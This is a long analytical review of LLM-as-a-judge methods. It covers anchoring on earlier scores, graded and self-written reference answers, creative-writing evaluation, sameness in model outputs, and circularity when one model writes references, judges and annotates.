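The judge can compare a candidate with the text of a graded reference. A score without the text can still change the judgment, even though it gives the judge nothing to compare the candidate with.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing an earlier score for an answer changes how a judge scores it. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, for a total of about 185,000 scores. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from below 4, the acceptance threshold, so it contained no information about quality.

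Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition than without the extra details. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. For creative writing, the average drop across all judges was 0.28 points.

GPT-4.1's average score for one creative text fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score, and it made almost no difference whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, though, the new score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier one. Telling the model to disregard the earlier score removed the link between the two scores but not the overall drop, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the drop larger. The earlier score always came with an attempt number, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the score itself. It also didn't test high earlier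 scores, which might have raised the new ones.

The experiment differs from showing graded references because its score was random and referred to the answer under evaluation, while the label "Poor" on a silver answer refers to another text and is at least meant to be accurate. So the results aren't evidence that silver answers mislead judges, but they are a good reason not to show the judge any earlier scores for the candidates. The ranking wouldn't change if every candidate's score fell by the same amount, but if revised jokes were shown with an old score and new jokes weren't, the revised ones would be at a disadvantage.

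Some prompts show both kinds of information. One printed in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) includes other responses to the same request, with their human scores, as "calibration anchors". Such a prompt makes it hard to tell whether the judge learns from the responses or is drawn towards the scores. The interview study found that the last example's score could dominate. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a related bias, in which the balance of positive and negative verdicts among the examples affects the judge's own verdicts. An evaluator could check for these effects by removing the scores but keeping the responses, or by changing the order of the examples.

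### Stronger candidates need better references

The best level for a reference depends on how good the candidates are. Don-Yehiya and colleagues define a mediocre anchor relative to the models under evaluation and conclude that stronger models need a better anchor. The same applies to silver answers. A current model will rarely write a joke as bad as the two lowest levels in the LINKAGE prompt, so references at those levels would separate almost none of the candidates.

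Suppose half of the candidates beat the Excellent answer, 40% fall between Excellent and Good, and 10% fall between Good and Fair. The five references then separate 1 − (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 58% of pairs. Replacing Poor and Bad with two better answers, one splitting the top group in half and the other splitting the second group in half, would raise this to about 79%.

A reference above Excellent is hard to find because the model's Excellent answer may already be the best it can write. A strong candidate from an earlier round could serve as one. It would also be a real answer instead of one written to match a quality level, but somebody would still have to confirm that it is better than the existing references.

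A short trial can show whether the levels need to change. The evaluator places several candidates for each of a few questions and counts how many pairs land in different gaps. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that ten questions and as few as three models were enough to estimate an anchor's informativeness, and that these estimates correlated at 0.86 or higher with the results from all 750 questions. Estimates for silver answers may be less stable, because the model writes a new set for every question.

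It makes sense to keep one weak reference even if it separates no candidates, because it can reveal a set in which every joke is terrible. Changing the levels also makes positions hard to compare over time, since second place among this year's references may require a better joke than first place did last year. Ranking one batch of candidates against both the old and the new references would show how the two scales correspond.

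In joint ranking, weak references could in principle help the judge even if every candidate beats them. For example, the judge can learn from a Poor joke without a pun that puns matter. But if every candidate has a pun, knowing this doesn't help the judge order them, and examples that distinguish a good pun from a mediocre one should help more. An evaluator could test this by repeating the MinosEval experiment with only the top three silver answers, only the bottom three, and all five, and comparing the results separately for strong and weak candidates.

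## Does it matter who writes the reference answer?

Who writes the reference matters less than whether it is correct and whether the prompt explains how to use it. A judge can write its own reference for a question it can answer, but on harder questions the reference contains the judge's own mistakes. For stories, even references by human writers can lower a judge's agreement with human ratings.

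Judges in these studies saw one reference, or several of similar quality, but never a set that ranged from good to poor. The results therefore apply most directly to the best answer in such a set and provide no evidence about who should write the poor ones.

### Instructions mattered more than authorship

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters as judges choosing the better of two answers. The 1,385 pairs came from five datasets with human preferences, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. GPT-4o, which the researchers considered stronger than all eleven judges, wrote the references.

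| Prompt | Author of the reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Existing prompt | No reference | 72.3% |
| Existing prompt | The judge | 73.3% |
| Existing prompt | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| New prompt | No reference | 73.7% |
| New prompt, "which answer is more similar?" (RefMatch) | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| New prompt, explains how to use the reference (RefEval) | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

Replacing the judge's own reference with GPT-4o's added only 0.7 points under the existing prompt, and then switching to the RefEval prompt added another 5.1. The RefEval prompt instructs the judge to check the candidates' facts against the reference, work out why the reference succeeds, and compare how closely each candidate matches it.

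Some of the 5.1 points came from better general instructions, since the new prompt also beat the existing one by 1.4 points when neither included a reference. The instructions on using the reference account for the remaining 3.7 points or so, which is still roughly five times the effect of having a better author write the reference.

Weak judges gained the most. Compared with the new prompt without a reference, RefEval raised Mistral-7B from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama-3-8B from 72.3% to 77.5%. Llama-3.1-70B gained only 0.3 points, and Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.9.

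For a graded set, the equivalent would be a prompt that explains what the levels are for. For example, it could tell the judge to find what makes the Good joke better than the Fair one, then look for that quality in the candidates. Copying the RefEval prompt itself would be a mistake because that prompt discourages any content beyond the reference, so a joke could lose points for an extra pun.

### Weaker authors and several references

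Shi and colleagues also tried references by two smaller models, using the RefEval prompt. The table shows average accuracy on four of the five datasets.

| Author of the reference | Judge: Llama-3.1-70B | Judge: Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 83.4% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 73.5% |

References written by a weaker model can still help a stronger judge. Mistral-Nemo was a far worse judge than Llama-3.1-70B, yet its references raised Llama's accuracy by 1.8 points. Tulu's references made almost no difference to Llama's accuracy. They look much more useful in the text because the researchers compare these scores with a baseline of 80.3%, which appears to be Llama's score on one difficult dataset alone.

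The paper's closest test of a graded set of references put three references in one prompt. Accuracy was 76.2% when the judge was asked to consider the candidates' overall similarity to all three, and 74.8% when it was asked to consider their similarity to the closest one. With a single reference, RefMatch reached 77.0% and RefEval 78.2%. Judging the pair separately with each of the three references and taking a majority vote worked better, at 78.9%.

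In another test, which used references by several leading models, voting raised accuracy from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Using several good answers therefore helped only slightly, and putting them in the same prompt seems to have done harm. A graded set might avoid this problem because its answers differ in quality.

### When the judge writes its own reference

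An average can hide the main weakness of a self-written reference. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) separated the questions a judge could answer from those it couldn't. Six models answered 200 questions on mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and analysts marked each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges and chose between a correct and an incorrect answer.

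The table shows the judges' agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is unweighted here, unlike the weighted kappa used for the essays. "Own" and "human" indicate who wrote the reference.

| Judge | Could answer: none | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Couldn't answer: none | Couldn't answer: own | Couldn't answer: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
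| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

All five judge models benefited from their own reference answers on questions they could answer, but not on the others, where human references helped a lot. When judges graded answers one at a time, their own references sometimes helped slightly on questions they had got wrong, but human references again helped much more.

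The human references had an advantage that could inflate these figures, because the analysts saw the same references as the judge when they marked the answers. This matters little when a question has a single correct answer, but it would matter a great deal for jokes, where raters who had just read a reference joke might favour similar ones.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined more closely when answering first helps. Eleven judges marked other models' answers as correct or incorrect, using two prompts. Both prompts told the judge to solve the question itself while judging, but the second also included, as a reference, an answer the judge had written before it saw the answer it was judging.

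On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, answering first made judges much better at catching errors when their own answer was right. Their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) on wrong candidate answers were between 0.78 and 0.97, compared with 0.46 to 0.75 for reasoning alone. Without their own answer as a reference, most judges were too ready to call an answer correct. But answering first made judges worse when their own answer was wrong. Overall, it helped judges that could correctly answer more than half of the questions, though Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ for other datasets.

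The paper's main result is an increase of about 0.35 in the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly, after accounting for whether the candidate was right. This doesn't mean that accuracy rises by 35 points, because a judge that relies on its own answer tends to be right when that answer is right and wrong when it is wrong. The correlation can therefore rise even if the judge makes as many mistakes as before. The result is more useful for choosing a judge, since it suggests picking a model that answers the questions well.

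Lin and colleagues also included creative writing and role-play. For these tasks, each judge decided which of two texts was better, then used that verdict as a reference for checking another model's verdict. The correlation on writing tasks reached 0.93 for one judge, which mainly shows that the judge stayed consistent with its first verdict. The judges didn't write stories themselves, so the study didn't test whether writing a story helps a model judge other stories.

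When the task is to write a joke, a weak joke labeled "Excellent" is the closest equivalent to a wrong reference answer. A model that mistakes its own weak joke for an excellent one when writing may make the same mistake when judging. If a different model writes the reference, the judge may get a better example than it could have written itself.

### Wrong references and human corrections

Human references worked well for Krumdick and colleagues mainly because they were correct. GPT-4o's references did almost as well once people had confirmed that they were right. An evaluator can therefore have a model write the reference and a person check it, which usually takes less work than writing one. In the LINKAGE experiments, silver lists that no one had checked also compared well with human-graded ones.

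Skipping the check is riskier when an answer can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 GPT-4 references from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One reference gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

When the researchers deliberately supplied wrong references, judges rejected more correct answers. Unrelated references didn't have this effect, so a nearly right reference can do more damage than an obviously useless one. Sometimes a judge overruled the wrong reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) likewise reports that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with their own knowledge. A judge should overrule a reference only when it is wrong, so an evaluator should tell the judge whether a person has checked it.

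Human corrections can also help strong judges. Shi and colleagues tested this on 319 pairs of answers in which the worse one has superficial appeal, such as better formatting or a more engaging tone. One of the researchers edited GPT-4o's references for 23 of the pairs without seeing the candidates.

| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o's references | With 23 references edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
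| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

The edits added 1.6 to 1.9 points, or five to six pairs out of 319. That is about a quarter of the 23 pairs whose references changed. However, the researchers chose these 23 from the pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its results on them had little room to get worse. Editing the references for 23 randomly chosen pairs would probably help less.

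### Turning the candidate into its own reference

A reference can be correct and still mislead the judge because the candidate takes a different approach. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RevisEval*, addressed this by making a new reference from each candidate:

1. A model receives the request, the candidate and the quality to be judged, and it improves the candidate. If the candidate is already good enough, the model returns it unchanged.
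2. The judge scores the original candidate with the revised version as its reference.

To compare two candidates, the method picks one at random for the model to revise. The method also gives the model the other candidate, with a warning that it may not be any better.

Suppose the candidate is "The baker loafed around all day" and the fixed reference is a joke about a baker who couldn't make enough dough. The two jokes use different puns, so a judge looking for similarity might mark the candidate down. A revision of the candidate could read "The baker loafed around all day. It was the yeast she could do." This keeps the candidate's idea, and a judge comparing the two can see that the original lacks a punchline.

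Zhang and colleagues give an example from a story task about a two-year-old eating an apple. In the candidate's clumsy ending, the child drops some apples and struggles with them. In the human reference, the child chokes on a piece of apple and spits it out. People gave the candidate an average of 3.8 out of 5. GPT-4 gave it 1 both without a reference and with the human reference, but 3 when the reference was a revision of the candidate that told the same events more fluently.

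The overall results for stories followed the same pattern. With GPT-4 as the judge, Spearman's rho (times 100) was 33.3 without a reference, 24.9 with a human reference and 35.3 with a revised candidate. For translation, where good answers resemble each other more, human references and revisions both raised rho from 43.4 to 45.3.

The researchers also tested the method on three sets of requests to chatbots that had no human references. The reference was either an answer GPT-4 wrote directly or a candidate response it revised. The table shows how often GPT-4, as the judge, agreed with human preferences.

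| Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4's direct answer | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% |
| Revised candidate | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% |

On AlpacaFarm, the direct answer made the judge worse and the revision made it better, a difference of 5.2 points. The direct answer was slightly more useful on LLMBar, which tests whether an answer follows precise instructions that can often be followed well in only one way.

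The extra model call doesn't seem to explain the gains. Judging each pair three times without a reference and taking a majority vote reached 81.2%, 71.9% and 74.9% on the three sets, below the revision method each time.

Authorship mattered more here for a small judge. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B separately for each way of judging, and its average accuracy on the three sets was as follows:

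| Author | Direct answer as reference | Revised candidate as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4 | 68.8% | 70.4% |

Without a reference, the trained judge reached 59.9%. Having GPT-4 write the reference instead of Llama added 3.7 to 4.5 points, while revising the candidate instead of answering directly added only 0.8 to 1.6. One possible reason this differs from Shi and colleagues' result is that this judge had been trained to use references, so it may benefit more from a better one.

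Revision is less suitable for ranking many candidates, because each score then depends on a different reference. If the reviser can't improve a dull joke, it may return the joke unchanged and make it look perfect. The method also takes 12 calls to score six candidates one by one, or 30 to compare every pair once. Revising one strong candidate and placing the result at the top of a graded set would take fewer calls. All candidates would then be judged against the same references, though the one that was revised might have an unfair advantage.

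### Judging with references during training

A judge's verdicts can also serve as training data, and small improvements in judging may then add up. Shi and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 60,000 requests. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote one reference for each request.

Each small model first learned to imitate the references. It then wrote five new answers to each request and judged all ten pairs itself. The best and worst answers became a training pair for direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the other. The table shows the scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where each model's answers were compared with GPT-4's.

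| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Plus self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Plus self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Showing the references to the judge added between 2.3 and 5.6 points. The final models roughly matched or outperformed models trained with ArmoRM, a separate scoring model that learned from preference data.

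In a repeat of the Llama experiment, GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3, wrote the references. They still improved self-judging, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. But the AlpacaEval score after imitation alone was only 28.7, compared with 53.9 when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references. A better writer can therefore matter a great deal when a model imitates the references, even if it matters less when a judge only consults them.

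Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the benchmark requests by type. References substantially improved both models' self-judging on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, they still helped Llama considerably but helped Qwen less. The researchers suggest that references are harder to use on open-ended tasks and that Llama coped better because it had already been trained more extensively to follow instructions. Their tests of judging accuracy can't settle the question, because they left brainstorming and open-ended questions out of one of the five datasets, partly because human preferences on such tasks are more subjective.

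## Do reference answers help when originality is what counts?

Reference answers may help a model judge creative writing, but the evidence is limited. In the main experiment on stories, having the judge analyse the texts before giving a verdict helped at least as much as showing it a reference, and doing both was only slightly better. Silver references also carry a risk, because models tend to answer a creative request with the same few ideas, and a judge may reward candidates for sharing them.

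Suppose the request is for a metaphor about time. A silver set might have "Time is a river that carries us from the springs of childhood to the open sea" at the top, "Time is like a river because it keeps moving" in the middle, and "Time is measured in hours" at the bottom. This gives the judge a scale it otherwise lacks.

Suppose the two candidates are "Time is a river, and we are the leaves it carries away" and "Time is a landlord who raises the rent every year and never fixes the roof." A judge that looks for resemblance to the Excellent answer will prefer the river, while one that treats the references as a sample of what most writers would say will prefer the landlord. The label "Excellent" encourages judges to look for resemblance. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (Yang and Jin, 2024) recommends measuring stories by qualities that readers value instead of only comparing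 them with an existing text, because storytelling is open-ended.

### Magazine stories as references

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested references on creative writing. They took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and, for each, three stories written from its plot, one each by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early Claude model. The judge ranked the three model stories using the magazine story as the reference, and the researchers compared its ranking with one by human experts.

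The judge applied 14 tests from the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a checklist based on a psychological test of creativity. Three of them concern originality: whether the story avoids clichés, has an original form, and would give an average reader a unique idea. The others cover things like the ending, sensory detail and the complexity of the characters.

For each test, the judge compared a model story with the reference magazine story and gave one of five verdicts, from significantly better (+2) to significantly worse (−2). It did this twice, once with each text first. A story passed if its two verdicts added up to at least −2, so a story judged slightly worse both times still passed. Its final score was the number of tests it passed.

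| Judge | Rho, no reference | Rho, with reference | Pairs in the right order, no reference | Pairs in the right order, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 64% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.38 | 64% | 72% |
| Qwen2-72B | −0.12 | 0.22 | 58% | 61% |

These seemingly large gains come from a small test. Twelve plots with three stories each make 36 pairs, so Claude's improvement from 64% to 75% means it ordered 27 pairs correctly instead of 23. The researchers also tried four passing thresholds and kept the one with the best results on these same stories. With the other three, Claude's rho was between 0.20 and 0.37, which is still above the baseline.

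The new prompt added the reference and also told the judge to analyse the stories before giving its verdict. Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately.

| Method | Claude 3.5 | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Reference only | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Analysis only | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.22 |

When the judge analysed the stories before ranking them, the reference raised average rho by only 0.04 for Claude and 0.06 for Qwen. Swapping two neighbouring stories in a perfect ranking of three lowers rho for that plot from 1 to 0.5 and the average over 12 plots by 0.04, so the extra benefit of the reference is about the size of one such mistake.

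A second experiment used references that were more like silver ones. People had scored 50 texts, ten for each of five storylines, on a ten-point scale. The highest-scoring texts, which GPT-4 had written, served as the references. With the full method, rho rose from 0.53 to 0.68 for Qwen but only from 0.69 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. This fits the pattern on other tasks, where references helped weak judges most. But Qwen's gain again includes the effect of the analysis, and human scores had already shown that GPT-4's texts were good, whereas the quality of a typical silver answer is unknown.

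In the magazine experiment, every candidate also followed the plot of its reference, so the judge could compare how originally each model told the story but not how original its plot was. An evaluator ranking jokes or metaphors usually cares about the idea as well as the wording.

Li and colleagues point out that their method would fail if every candidate were far worse than the reference, because all of them would get the lowest verdict. A graded set of references could solve this by including weaker ones, but they did not try one.

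### Full marks for every model-written story

A judge can learn from a graded set only if it detects differences between the levels. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found that one judge, Llama-3.3-70B, detected almost no differences among model-written stories. They collected 100 stories by people from an online writing forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human raters and the judge scored every story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who wrote it. The judge scored each quality in a separate prompt, which defined the quality but included no reference answer.

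| Quality | Human raters, human stories | Human raters, model stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Human raters scored the two groups similarly, with significant differences only in elaboration and authenticity, where the models scored higher. Llama rated the model stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every model story a perfect score on six of them, including originality and creativity.

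Llama also ranked the human stories poorly. Its agreement with human raters (tau-b) was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It tended to give higher originality and novelty scores to stories whose wording was more predictable to a language model. This is the clearest sign that a judge may wrongly score typical model prose as original.

The study has several weaknesses. It tested only one judge, which is older than all five models that wrote the stories. Each story averaged about two human ratings, so the human scores were noisy. The two groups of stories also answered different prompts. Most raters were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, which may have made them read more like model prose.

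Tutone and colleagues showed the judge no references, so we can only infer how such a ceiling would affect a silver "Excellent" answer. If the judge rates any competent model story as perfectly original, a human story that readers find fresher could at best tie with the Excellent answer on originality. The Good and Fair answers might also look perfect to the judge, in which case a set of five references would provide little more information than a set of three. The judge would still see different labels on answers it rates equally, and might attribute the difference to length, polish or some other irrelevant feature.

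Direct comparison might separate answers that all get the top score, just as it broke most of GPT-5's ties. A deliberately dull Poor answer might also score below 5, so the lower half of the set could still be useful. An evaluator can check for a ceiling in advance by having the judge score the silver answers one at a time without their labels. If the top three all get full marks, the judge probably can't detect the differences the labels are meant to convey.

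### Judges do better when they compare stories

Other judges have agreed with readers more often when choosing between two stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,480 pairs of stories from the same writing forum. Both stories in a pair answered the same prompt, and the preferred one had clearly more reader votes even though it appeared later. The researchers balanced the pairs so that a judge could not succeed by always choosing the longer story.

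| Judge | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |
| Best judges trained on readers' votes | 78% |

These judges had no references, so the results show how much room there is for references to help. The results may understate how well current models would do, since all the general-purpose judges date from 2024 or early 2025. But they also overstate how well the judges did, because the researchers left out pairs with similar vote counts. The judges tested by Chen and colleagues did much worse on other creative texts.

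Votes also measure more than originality. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the preferred stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. But they acknowledge that votes also depend on factors such as when a story was posted and the author's reputation.

Their results also complicate the advice to have a judge analyse stories first. When they trained judges to write an explanation before choosing, accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. The trained judges were much smaller than Claude 3.5 and learned from explanations by GPT-4.1, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. An evaluator should still test whether the analysis step helps.

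Training on votes did not produce a good general judge of creative writing. One trained judge ranked new stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and people preferred its top choice to its bottom choice only 56% of the time. On five other tests of writing preferences, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 67% and was below 54% on four of them.

### One idea at five quality levels

A silver set can be narrow even when its quality levels are right. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

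For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Using several models to write the references, as Yang and colleagues did for LINKAGE, may therefore vary the wording more than the ideas.

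In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these figures exaggerate the sameness. Answers to different requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extreme, but two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Among answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains.

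Neither study compared the models with people. The critics tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. A comparison with people matters because they have described time as a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might repeat the metaphor too.

This sameness is a problem for an evaluator whether or not people share it. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, and in 85.1% of the answers that offered only one metaphor. If five silver answers were independent draws from that second group, all five would use the river about 45% of the time (0.851⁵). This is only a rough guide, because a model that writes all five in one call might vary them more or repeat itself more.

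MinosEval makes repetition more likely because the model is given the gold reference before it writes the silver answers and may copy from it, as it did in the example of the stressed user. If the gold reference compares time to a river, the silver answers may well do the same, leaving no reference similar to the landlord metaphor.

### When several answers are equally good

Creative requests often have several answers of similar quality, and a judge ranks these less reliably. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from language models, reward models (which predict human preferences) and judges. The scores correlated less with human ratings when the researchers left out unusually good and bad answers, and also for answers on which people disagreed.

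Part of the first result is a statistical effect. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 1/√(1² + 1²) = 0.71. Among answers whose quality varies only half as much, it falls to 0.5/√(0.5² + 1²) = 0.45, although the judge is just as accurate on each answer. So an evaluator should put less trust in the order of answers that are close in quality, but the result doesn't prove that judges have special difficulty with creative alternatives.

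Fan and colleagues nevertheless require a strict order from both the judge and the human annotators. This is reasonable if someone has to choose a single winner, and discussion among the annotators may have revealed small but real preferences. But if two answers are equally good, one order still counts as correct and the other as a mistake.

This limits how well even a perfect judge can do. Suppose three of six metaphors are equally good and the other three are equally bad. Nine of the 15 pairs have a real order. In the other six, the human ranking is arbitrary, and a perfect judge would match it half the time. On average, the judge would agree with the human ranking on 12 pairs and disagree on three, for a tau of (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. MinosEval's tau of 0.50 on the non-factoid AlignBench questions is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of those answers were equally good.

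Forcing answers into a strict order does more harm when the ranking is used as training data. Jiang and colleagues warn that scoring equally good answers differently teaches a model to overvalue one of them. If a judge slightly prefers river metaphors, a strict ranking turns it into a win every time, and the trained model will write about rivers even more often.

The simplest remedy is to let both the judge and the human raters declare ties, then measure agreement with tau-b. Li and colleagues allowed the verdict "the same" in their comparisons, but did not test whether this improved the rankings. Declaring a tie should not be too easy, because a judge could then avoid every difficult decision.

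### Criteria that leave out originality

Fan and colleagues say that answers to non-factoid questions focus on creative expression, yet their criteria for silver answers are accuracy, logic, conciseness and clarity. The criteria don't include interest, surprise, empathy or character development, which Yang and Jin list as the qualities of a story that depend most on personal taste.

These criteria can place a cliché at the top of the set. "Time is a river" is clear, concise and easy to follow. The landlord metaphor takes longer to understand, so a model following the criteria might rate it Fair. Factual accuracy is an odd standard for any metaphor, and judging an absurd joke on logic can lower its rating. The criteria work much better for requests for advice.

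Adding originality to the list would make sense but may not be enough. Tutone and colleagues gave Llama a definition of originality that mentioned avoiding clichés, and it still gave every model story full marks. Li and colleagues included three tests of originality among their 14 and got better results, but did not report how well the judge did on those three alone.

Originality can also conflict with the other criteria. An answer can be original but confusing, or clear but stale, so a single set of references ranked from Excellent to Bad can't represent both originality and clarity. A separate set of references for originality would solve this, but each question would then need a second ranking.

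### Ways to make the references more varied

The easiest change is to ask the model for less obvious ideas when it writes the silver answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five such prompts on 12 topics with 15 models. In one prompt, they told the model to write as a poet known for startling images. In another, they told it to consider which metaphor most language models would choose and then choose a different one.

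With these two prompts, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be sorted by idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would produce the same variety, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that fitted no clear idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The researchers did not assess the quality of the answers or use them as references for a judge. A startling but incomprehensible metaphor could be a worse "Excellent" reference than a cliché.

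An evaluator could instead choose the ideas first and have the model write about each one at several levels. A river and a thief at three levels each would give six references, with neither idea always labeled high. This should keep the judge from scoring a response higher just for using a river. But it wouldn't show the judge how to rank a fresh idea above a stale one, because the river and the thief would be rated equally at every level. That would require placing a more surprising metaphor above an equally polished cliché, and a person would have to decide which idea is more surprising.

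On other tasks, putting more references in the same prompt didn't always help. Shi and colleagues got better results by using each reference separately and taking a majority vote. For creative requests, it may therefore be safer to rank the candidates several times, with a different silver set each time, and average the rankings.

Another option is to tell the judge that the silver answers show common ideas as well as quality levels, and that a response earns no credit for originality for ideas it shares with them. Typical answers would then help the judge recognize unoriginal ideas. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tried this, and it would work only if the set contained the most common ideas.

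Measuring rarity with a formula is a poor substitute for judging originality. The Creativity Index measures how much of a text's wording does not already appear on the web, but Tutone and colleagues found that its correlation with human ratings of creativity was only 0.07. Schaeffer and colleagues found that embedding similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. It is more reliable to label each candidate's main idea and report how many others use it. This count belongs alongside the quality ranking, since a rare idea can still be a bad one.

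An evaluator could test whether silver references make a judge favour familiar ideas by having it rank the same creative answers with and without them. Before seeing the references, human raters would score each candidate separately for originality and overall quality. They would then mark whether it shares its main idea with a silver answer. If candidates with a shared idea move up the ranking when the references are present, while equally good candidates with other ideas move down, the judge is rewarding resemblance to the references. Repeating the test with a more varied silver set would show whether variety removes this bias.

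## When does grading against a model's own answers become circular?

Grading against a model's own answers becomes circular when the evidence that the grades are right comes from the same model. A judge that wrote its own reference answers can still be tested fairly if the people who ranked the candidate responses never saw its output. If the model also helped produce the "human" rankings, the test partly measures whether the model agrees with itself.

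### One model in several roles

The risk depends on what else the model does besides writing the silver answers and judging.

| Additional role | What the overlap can distort |
|---|---|
| None | The standard, because one taste shapes both the examples and the verdicts |
| Author of a candidate | The ranking, because the model's own answer may rise |
| Annotator | The measured accuracy, because the judge gets credit for repeating its earlier opinions |
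| Trainer of the next model | The next model, which learns the judge's tastes and then gets inflated scores from the same judge |

A judge model that favors river metaphors will underrate every response without one, whoever wrote it. If it favors its own writing, it will underrate only the responses competing with its own answer. Comparing its rankings with independent human rankings can reveal both problems. Rankings that the model helped to make may hide them, because those rankings also reflect its tastes.

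In MinosEval, GPT-4o also wrote a candidate response and drafted rankings for the annotation. The students changed 98.4% of those drafts, but a ranking counts as changed even if only one of its 15 pairs was swapped.

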